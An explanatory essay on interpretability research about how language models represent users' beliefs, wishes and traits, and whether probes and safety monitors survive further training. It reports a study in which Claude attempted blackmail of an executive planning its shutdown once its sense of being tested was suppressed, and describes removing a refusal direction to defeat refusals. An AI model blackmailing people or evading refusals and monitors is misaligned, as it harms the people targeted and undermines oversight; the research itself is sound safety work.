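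### Where she ends and her assistant begins

A person can merge with a machine without surgery. Suppose the smoker keeps her reasons for quitting in an AI assistant, asks it what to do when she craves a cigarette, and usually accepts its answer as her own opinion. An AI extrapolating her wishes would have to decide whether the assistant is part of her.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They stress that Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it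 easily and trusts it automatically. They also mention that he had consciously accepted the information earlier, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that something can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. On their view, Otto has a poor memory, and his notebook is a useful tool outside his mind. Robert Rupert added that human memory has patterns that notebooks lack, such as old associations interfering with learning new ones, so psychologists have little reason to class the two together.

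The smoker's assistant meets some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since she always has it with her and trusts it. But Otto's notebook contains only what he has put in it, while her assistant also produces opinions she has never considered. If it tells her that she values freedom more than health, she hasn't previously accepted this, even if she agrees at once. Prior acceptance, the condition Clark and Chalmers doubted, therefore seems important here. Requiring it would count her saved reasons as part of her mind but exclude the assistant's new suggestions, at least until she has thought about them.

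If the assistant is the same AI that extrapolates her wishes, it may end up extrapolating itself. A simple model shows how a small error could grow. Let *h* be how strongly she wants to quit on a scale of 0 to 100, and let *h*₀ be what it would be without the assistant. The AI estimates *h* but always guesses too high by an amount *b*, and tells her its estimate. Her new view is a mixture, with weight *k* on what the AI told her and 1 − *k* on her unaided opinion. If this continues until her view stops changing, then

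*h* = (1 − *k*)*h*₀ + *k*(*h* + *b*), which gives *h* = *h*₀ + *b* × *k*/(1 − *k*).

If the AI's error is one point, her view moves by one point when she gives the AI half the weight, by nine points at 90%, and by 99 points at 99%, unless it reaches the end of the scale first. The AI would still be only one point off in predicting what she now says, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Neither would the agent-finding method that merges a human and a robot serving her goals into one agent.

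Designers could tell the AI to extrapolate what the smoker would have wanted without the assistant. This is a sensible way to break the loop for a woman who started using it last month. For someone like Otto, it would mean extrapolating a person who has lost most of his memories. It may be better to keep what people have stored in their machines and remove only the advice of the system doing the extrapolating. But after twenty years of conversation, much of what the smoker has stored may have begun as that advice.

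## What language models represent about people, their beliefs and their desires

When the smoker writes to the clinic's chatbot, a language model turns each word or part of a word (a token) into a long list of numbers. It revises each list layer by layer before producing a reply. Researchers call these numbers activations. If some of them stand for her age, her beliefs or her wish to quit, a designer could try to use those numbers to point an AI at her.

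Experiments have found fairly good evidence that language models track people's beliefs, at least in short stories. The evidence that they track desires is much weaker.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

To read a property from a network, researchers collect texts that they know have or lack the property, such as conversations with older and younger users, and record the network's activations on them. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of the property as σ(w·x + b). Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights the probe gives them, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new texts, the activations contain information about it.

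The model may not use that information, though. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activation x, giving x + αv. In patching, they run the model on two texts and copy some activations from one run into the other.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show why the second step matters. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. In one example, they could read "Spanish" from the activations whatever the task was. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the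 passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

A probe could therefore read the smoker's wish correctly from a chatbot whose advice doesn't depend on it.

### What a character in a story believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and then a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The statement "the pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

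Researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true in a story. Probes on most heads could not predict whether a character believed the statement, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

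They then steered the most informative heads and asked the model what the character believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added to Mistral's activations | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
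| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| "This is false" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Steering the model towards "the character believes this" had almost no effect, even though a probe could read that belief. The researchers suggest that the model's record of the facts may have overpowered it. Steering along the combined direction worked much better.

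Steering could have produced that improvement by pushing the model towards answering "the character is mistaken", even if the model ignored what the character saw. We can check this because the two versions of a scenario have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has usually given the same answer to both. For Mistral, the share of such scenarios fell from 66% (95 + 33 − 2 × 31) to 35% (85 + 66 − 2 × 58), so steering made its answers depend more on what the character saw. For another model, DeepSeek-7B, the share rose from 46% to 61%. Its false-belief score also rose, from 47% to 74%, but mostly because it answered more often that the character was mistaken, whether or not that was true.

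*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces how a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Next to each drink, it also stores the marks of the matching character and container. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the word for the drink. The researchers call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

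Their clearest evidence comes from patching. In one story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another, the right answer is tea, which is the drink mentioned first. The researchers copied activations at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story:

- Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the activations contained the word itself.
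- Copying them anywhere between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations must have meant something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another mark for that sentence. It later uses this mark to add what Carla knows to Bob's beliefs. The researchers are less sure what information this step retrieves.

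These experiments, each on 80 cases that the model answered correctly, are strong evidence that it does more than match familiar phrases. The mechanism also appears in two other models and in stories from the collection that Zhu and colleagues used. The findings are weaker evidence that the model represents minds, because the mechanism resembles a filing system in which Bob is little more than "the first character". It would be the same if Bob were forgetful or tended to doubt what he sees.

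### How small changes break the tests

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by asking, for example, where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out of the room. Language models' training data includes many versions of such tests, so a correct answer might come from memorization.

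In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 misjudge what a character believes. The model correctly predicted that someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate. It made the same prediction when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn.

Changing the question can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues list results for older models on their collection of stories. GPT-3.5 answered both versions of a scenario correctly 53% of the time when asked what the character believed, but only 17% when asked what she would do. GPT-4 scored 97% and 79% on these questions, but 40% when it had to infer a character's belief from her action. An AI would have to make the same kind of inference to learn what the smoker thinks from what she does.

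Michal Kosinski replied to the critics in 2024 with a stricter test. A model passed a task only if it answered eight versions correctly, including several in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did badly at recognising when a speaker had unknowingly offended someone. It did much better when they asked which explanation was more likely instead of asking for a definite answer. They concluded that it had made the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

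These models are now old, and their failures don't show what current models can do. The criticism of the method still applies, because a model could get a high score on familiar stories in several ways. Patching can distinguish between some of these, so it is more informative than another set of scores.

### A chatbot's estimate of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot represents about its user, rather than about a character in a story. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class, and trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. To read an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and probed its last token. The probes were right for 94% to 98% of the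 conversations not used to train them.

A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message, was slightly less accurate but better for steering. The researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite values of the attribute and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the intended kind of user. GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions when the researchers steered with these probes, and on 80% to 93% when they used the more accurate ones. Steering also had effects that a user might never notice. After the researchers set a user's social class to low, the chatbot wrongly claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

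Chen and colleagues then showed these estimates to 19 people as they chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). The participants were few and highly educated, so these figures are rough.

One man found that the chatbot had classified him as a woman and was recommending dresses. The advice matched the probe's mistaken estimate of his gender, so the probe had correctly read how the model represented him. An AI whose goal referred to this representation would try to please the woman it represented instead of the actual user.

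The high accuracy may also have a simpler source in the wording of the users' messages. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from those messages, with no language model, scored 91% to 98% on the same conversations. It scored 76% to 90% when trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on those written by LLaMa2Chat, so part of the signal was the writing style of the model that had invented the users. Chen and colleagues had taken the rise in accuracy in later layers as a sign that their probes relied on more than the text. The classifier's scores mean that high accuracy can't establish that the model represents its users, though the model may still do so.

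Steering still shows that the directions affect the answers. But a direction that makes advice sound suitable for a woman could represent "a female user" or a style of advice common in women's magazines, and answers to the hairstyle question can't show which. A better test would be to steer the model and then ask it something unrelated to style, such as which of two people in a shared conversation wrote a message.

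A probe's accuracy also depends on whether its training texts state an attribute or only suggest it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on explicit cues, such as a user giving her age, were almost perfect on similar examples but failed to detect what a model had inferred about users from natural conversation. A probe trained on people who write "I want to quit" might likewise miss someone who wants to quit but never says so directly.

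### Emotions and character traits

Emotions are closer to desires than age or education are. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all emotions. These directions responded to meaning as well as to words. When a user wrote that she felt great after taking Tylenol for pain, raising the dose in her message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" direction more active.

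According to the researchers, the activity on the user's words in that message reflects the model's assessment of her situation. She isn't terrified, so a designer who treated the activity as a measure of her feelings would get them wrong, although it could still be useful to someone who wanted to help her.

The researchers also had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant felt different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The same directions appeared when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore has no representation reserved for the user's emotions.

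They also did not find anything that recorded one person's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a probe to look for such a record by choosing among 15 emotions. It was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of its training data. The model can still retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant later in a text. If a text said that one friend was calm and another was angry, a later "her" reactivated the emotion of the friend it referred to.

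Character traits last longer than emotions. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a written description of the trait. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and measuring activity along it helps monitor a model. *Neural Transparency* (2025) notes that this method takes less data than training a probe. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) warns that such vectors can also pick up the wording of the prompts, and that adding them too strongly can damage the model's replies.

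Persona vectors describe the character that the model is playing, which is usually the assistant. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) come closer to describing other people in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They compared trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with millions of people's ratings of fictional characters. The two main dimensions in the model, social warmth and intellectual competence, matched the ones that organise human impressions. The directions also gave personality profiles that agreed with human ratings when applied to held-out dialogue.

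This is good evidence that the model has learned how people see one another. But an AI meant to serve the smoker would run the same risk by relying on this representation as by learning from the clinic's raters. If most readers would see her as weak-willed, a direction that matches their ratings will represent her that way too.

### Concepts a model can report

Some of what a network represents affects what it says about a subject, and much of it does not. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to separate the two. For each layer they calculate J = E[∂h_final/∂h], the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations h on the last layer's activations, at the same position and later ones in the text. They average over a thousand texts, so J captures what an activation generally disposes the model to say. Combining J with the model's vocabulary gives one direction for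 each token.

The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

In another experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping in another concept's lens part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

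An ordinary probe for "wants to quit" could therefore find mostly the part that has little effect on what the model reports. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it might show "quit" or "smoking" but has no direction for this woman's wish to quit. The researchers compare their findings with the global workspace theory of consciousness but don't claim that the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison.

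### Whether models represent what people want

None of these experiments isolates a person's desire the way Prakash and colleagues isolated a belief. The stories state their characters' desires outright, such as Noor's desire to make a good cappuccino with oat milk, so the model never has to infer them. Zhu and colleagues did find that the belief directions were especially sensitive to words describing what a character wanted, did and saw.

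Sofroniew and colleagues studied the assistant's own preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating, which was higher the more often it won. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. This shows that emotion directions affect which activities the model chooses, but not that the model represents which activities a user would choose.

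A less reassuring kind of evidence comes from a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read about the affair, Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed its representations that the scenario was a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Blackmail works only on someone who wants to keep a secret, so the model had presumably represented the executive's desire to hide the affair, and in those 13 runs it used that desire against him.

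Beliefs are easier to study than desires, partly because researchers know the right answer. If Noor didn't see the swap, she believes the pitcher still contains oat milk. Desires are harder to infer from events, since someone smoking a cigarette may be content to smoke or may want to quit and lack the willpower. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing pairs of stories. In one, a woman refuses a cigarette because she wants to quit, and in the other because she dislikes the brand. If copying activations from the first story into the second made the model predict that she would accept nicotine patches, this would be evidence that it had represented her reason. But a story's writer decides what its characters want, and researchers can't settle what a real smoker wants that way.

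### Whether a model's words refer to anyone

This leaves open whether a model's representation of a person is about that person. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them so well that the other doesn't notice. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so it has no useful answer.

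Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that the text models learn from has a history that connects it to the world. Their argument draws on the causal view of reference that Kripke and Putnam defended. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A language model has such a connection, since many of the sentences it learned from go back to people who met Churchill or read about him.

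A sceptic can answer that a causal history isn't enough. Kripke held that someone who learns a name has to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If you call your pet aardvark Napoleon, you aren't talking about the emperor, even though you got the name from him. It is unclear whether a model has such an intention or anything that could serve the same purpose. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested in 2023 that some kinds of training could give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world.

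The octopus argument is also weaker against current models, many of which process images and operate software, and as a prediction it failed when models got better at giving practical advice. The case that a model refers to a particular person seems stronger for famous people than for the smoker. The history of the training text may connect "Churchill" to Churchill, but the text probably contains nothing about the smoker. If the chatbot refers to her at all, it does so because she typed the message it is answering.

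No probe can detect that connection, because the same text would produce the same activations whether a real woman or another language model had written it. The users in Chen and colleagues' training conversations, for example, were imaginary. An AI that needs to serve the woman must therefore combine what it reads in the network with evidence about who is typing.

### Characters, users and living people

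An extrapolation base has to contain real individuals, but models seem to represent characters, users and living people with many of the same mechanisms. The emotion directions work for "Person 1" as well as for a user, and a search for everyone to whom a model attributes beliefs would return the fictional Noor as well as the real people who read about her.

A model's representation of its user usually concerns a real person, but it may cover little more than a few broad attributes, and it is tied to the user's role in the conversation rather than to a particular person. If the smoker hands her phone to her niece, the model may gradually revise its estimates of the user's age and education without representing that a different person is now typing.

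Models' knowledge of particular living people is closest to what a base requires, but it is patchy. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about people whose names it recognised, or invent facts about people whose names it didn't. Models probably contain little or no information about most of the billions of people in Yudkowsky's base.

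The list of people would therefore have to come from outside the model, perhaps from a census or contact with each person. A model could then help interpret what those people say and do. The evidence so far suggests that it would be better at working out what the smoker has seen or been told than what she wants.

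## Whether internal markers for human concepts survive further training

Suppose researchers have found a direction in the activations of the clinic's language model that marks what a user wants, and the clinic relies on a probe that reads it. If the model's developer then trains the model further, the clinic needs to know whether the direction still marks what a user wants.

After further training, the same direction might still represent the wish. The direction might also rotate, so that the model represents the wish as clearly as before but along a different line. The concept could split if the model began to distinguish wanting to quit from wishing one wanted to, or merge with another if the model stopped distinguishing what users want from what they ask for. Or the direction could stay the same but track something else, such as how highly a user will rate the reply.

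| What training does | The old probe | A probe retrained on the same labelled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the direction alone | Works as before | Does no better |
| Rotates the direction | Loses accuracy | Recovers it |
| Splits or merges the concept | Works on some messages | May need new labels, or may fail |
| Makes the direction track ratings | Looks accurate where wishes and ratings agree | Looks accurate on the same messages |

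### What a loss of accuracy shows

Suppose half of the clinic's messages come from people who want to quit smoking and half from people who don't. Along one direction in the model's activations, the first group averages +2 and the second averages −2. Within each group, the activations are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe along that direction labels everything above zero "wants to quit". It mislabels a message only when the message's activation is more than two standard deviations from its group's average, toward the other group's average. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

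If training rotates the direction by an angle θ and the probe stays fixed, the group averages along the probe shrink to ±2 cos θ while the spread stays the same. The accuracy becomes Φ(2 cos θ):

| Angle between the probe and the new direction | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 97.7% |

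If the direction the model now uses for the wish is at 90° to the old probe's direction, the probe does no better than chance, even though the model still represents the wish just as well. A drop in the probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

Training can also shift activations without rotating them. If it adds 2 to every activation along the original direction, the group averages become +4 and 0. The old probe then correctly classifies nearly everyone who wants to quit but misclassifies half of those who don't, so its accuracy falls to 75%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 restores the original accuracy.

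### Probes applied to updated models

Most of the measurements concern safety monitors, which are probes that flag harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which developers had trained mainly to predict text, and then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had been trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

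The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that share their alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The earlier example also predicts only a small loss at these angles. In the models trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two groups, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would predict. The earlier example assumes equal spread in every direction, which real activations don't have.

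Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports much worse results. Duan tested four monitors on two chat models at six depths, before and after routine updates. Compressing the models' weights did little harm, but light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. About one case in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

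The two studies agree better than these figures suggest. Duan's most stable monitor used the XSTest prompts, as Tsatsos did, and its performance dropped sharply in only 8% of cases. The least stable one detected personal information such as names and addresses, and its performance dropped sharply in 57%. Tsatsos also chose the best layer of each network, while Duan's figures cover all six depths. How well a probe survives therefore seems to depend heavily on what it detects, and good results for harmful requests may be weak evidence about a probe for wishes.

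Duan's evidence suggests that the concepts' representations rotated or shifted rather than disappeared. In the 42 cases Duan checked, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This recovered at least half the loss, the study's lenient standard for repair, in all 111 cases that needed it. The personal-information monitor returned almost exactly to its original level.

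A probe can keep a good AUC even when its scores shift, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released update. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons. If the spread of scores had stayed the same, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations could have caused the worst-case increase.

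Shire and Kim could correct such errors by resetting the threshold on stored prompts that they knew were harmless. To do the same, the clinic would need stored messages from people it knew didn't want to quit. Without them, a routine update might cause its AI to misclassify a seventh of those smokers as asking for help.

### Recognising something and acting on it

Some directions carry over to a further-trained model much better than others. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared a direction for whether a statement is true with a direction for refusing a request. They tested truth probes on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B using six collections of statements. Probes from the base version had accuracies within four percentage points of those from the chat version. Steering the chat version with the base version's truth direction also worked almost as well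 as steering it with its own.

The refusal direction didn't transfer the same way. Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction to stop the chat model from refusing harmful requests, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
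| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Another fine-tuned version of the same base | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

One explanation is that models learn to distinguish true from false statements while learning to predict text, and developers train them to refuse afterwards. A direction for what people want might be more like the truth direction, since predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want. A direction that makes a model serve those wants might be more like the refusal direction. If so, after an update the clinic might still be able to read the smoker's wish but no longer be able to change the advice she receives by steering the model.

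Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that further training can change how a model uses a representation in its answers. He compared six base models with their further-trained versions. When he asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Further training made these answers less accurate on average. For statements containing negations, probes told true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered badly, but further training corrected them.

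### Which kinds of training move directions most

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it first to imitate example conversations and then on preferences between answers. They may finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. Internal markers seem to move mostly early in this process. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a direction that marks whether a model is being tested, through the training stages of Olmo, a family of open models. Between the base model and the later versions, the direction differed by about 44° in the smaller model (cosine 0.72) and 34° in the larger one (0.83). Among the later versions, it differed by less than 4° (cosine at least 0.998).

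Other studies also found small effects from reinforcement learning. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that it hardly changed a model's activations on the same prompts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between activations before and after training. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examines directions that carry an instruction and finds that the final reinforcement stage added little to their effect. Tsatsos also cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. But the models studied are fairly small open ones, and the results may not hold for the largest systems, whose developers can use much more reinforcement learning.

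Directions for better reasoning transferred less well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve models' mathematics. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version of a model improved its base version only 28% to 38% as much as the base version's own vectors did.

Continued training can do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, in all six pairs tested. As in Duan's study, a map fitted without labels restored their accuracy. The paper also reports that training a model's activations towards what a probe could reconstruct removed other information, which newly trained probes couldn't recover.

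Ordinary training can make properties easier to read from a model's internals. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests new probes at successive points in the training of OLMo-3. With a million labels, the error for the smaller model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. The stages that turned it into an assistant lowered the error for truth probes further. If a direction for human wishes behaved the same way, further training would make those wishes easier to read, provided the direction could be found again.

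### Comparing whole dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, or features, without labels. It represents each activation as a combination of a few features, which researchers then interpret. If a base model's dictionary also fits the chat model trained from it, the same directions may still represent many of the same concepts.

According to Tsatsos, a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. The base dictionary for the first version of Google's Gemma 2B fitted the chat model poorly. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found closer agreement in Gemma 2 2B, where replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and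 0.886 in the chat model. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), base dictionaries still worked after further training in a model that writes by filling in masked words, except at the deepest layer.

These averages can't establish that any single feature kept its meaning, because a dictionary with thousands of entries could lose the feature for wanting to quit and still reconstruct nearly everything else. In another study that Tsatsos summarises, features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns.

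Crosscoders allow a more direct comparison by learning one dictionary for two models, with a pair of directions for each concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains how they separate concepts the models share from those only one has. If a concept's direction has zero length in the base model, researchers take the concept to be new. But the base model may represent the same concept as a combination of several others, so a concept that has only been reorganised can look new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) improves the search for real changes, finding features behind the trained behaviour in all ten deliberately altered models, compared with six for an earlier method.

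The same technique can follow a concept through pretraining. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), one feature of a small model responded to nouns that refer to one woman. Of its total effect across three training checkpoints, 55% was at one billion tokens, 10% at four billion and 34% at 286 billion. Someone who had checked only the first two might have concluded that the feature was disappearing.

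### Directions for people's character

A feature for nouns is very different from a representation of a person's wishes. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, are somewhat closer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model by having the model describe what a character called Alex would do.

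Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final vectors, an angle of about 73°. In the example with two groups of messages, a fixed probe at that angle would be right 73% of the time. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, although later ones usually had stronger effects.

The behaviors that the traits covered also changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined the text they had extracted each vector from. As training went on, the evil characters more often harmed people for pleasure, and the sycophantic ones less often avoided confronting a problem indirectly. The change in sycophancy didn't recur in a second family of models. A researcher who extracts "evil" again after more training may therefore get a somewhat different trait under the same name.

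Fine-tuning can also push a whole model along such a direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), models were trained on text from a steered model. Within 1,000 steps, their activations had moved in much the same direction as the original steering, even when that direction was random. A clinic that measured sycophancy with a fixed threshold might then see every conversation's score rise.

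None of these experiments tests whether a model's representation of what a user wants or believes survives further training. The closest evidence about beliefs is indirect. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning strengthened, rather than replaced, the components a model used to track which object had which property. Models appear to use a similar mechanism to track characters' beliefs, so that mechanism may survive fine-tuning too, but representations of what people want would need a separate test.

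### Retraining when nobody knows the answers

Retraining a probe requires activations paired with correct answers. After an update, the clinic could run its old labelled messages through the new model and fit a new probe. It would need no new labels, provided the old messages covered every kind of case it meant to use the probe on.

Labelled examples can't cover extrapolated preferences, because nobody can label what a smoker would want after years of reflection. If the new model has a direction for those preferences, labelled examples can't identify it.

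Retraining a probe on labels from easy cases can even select the wrong direction. Suppose the updated model represents what a user wants along one direction and what she writes along a perpendicular one. Each signal averages ±2, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If people say what they want in every labelled message, the most accurate probe lies halfway between the two directions. It is right Φ(2√2), or 99.8%, of the time, compared with 97.7% for a probe for the wish alone, so retraining selects the halfway probe. Now suppose a tobacco company's chatbot has persuaded people to write the opposite of what they want. On their messages, the halfway probe is right only 50% of the time, while the wish probe is still right 97.7% of the time.

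Something similar happened in Laubrock's training experiment, though in a model's answers rather than a probe. He added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the model's training data and taught it to say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on private chat messages, following the pattern of a probe trained on news.

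Duan's repair needs no labels because it translates the new model's activations into the old model's. The translation resembles de Blanc's map between two models, but researchers fit it to activations on shared texts instead of to predicted transitions. The repaired probe keeps the old probe's classifications, including its mistakes. If the old probe confused polite smokers with sincere ones, the repaired probe will too. It also won't gain any distinction that the new model has learned but the old one lacked.

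The clinic could also try to keep the probe accurate by making its readings part of the training goal. But training a model against a probe can make the probe stop tracking the concept. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with a probe that stayed fixed during training.

### How far this resembles an ontology shift

Fine-tuning experiments test one part of the problem. A goal that refers to a location in a network can stop referring to the intended concept if training moves that concept elsewhere. These experiments measure how often that happens and how easily researchers can find the concept again. The results are mostly encouraging, because a simple map or a retrained probe usually finds it.

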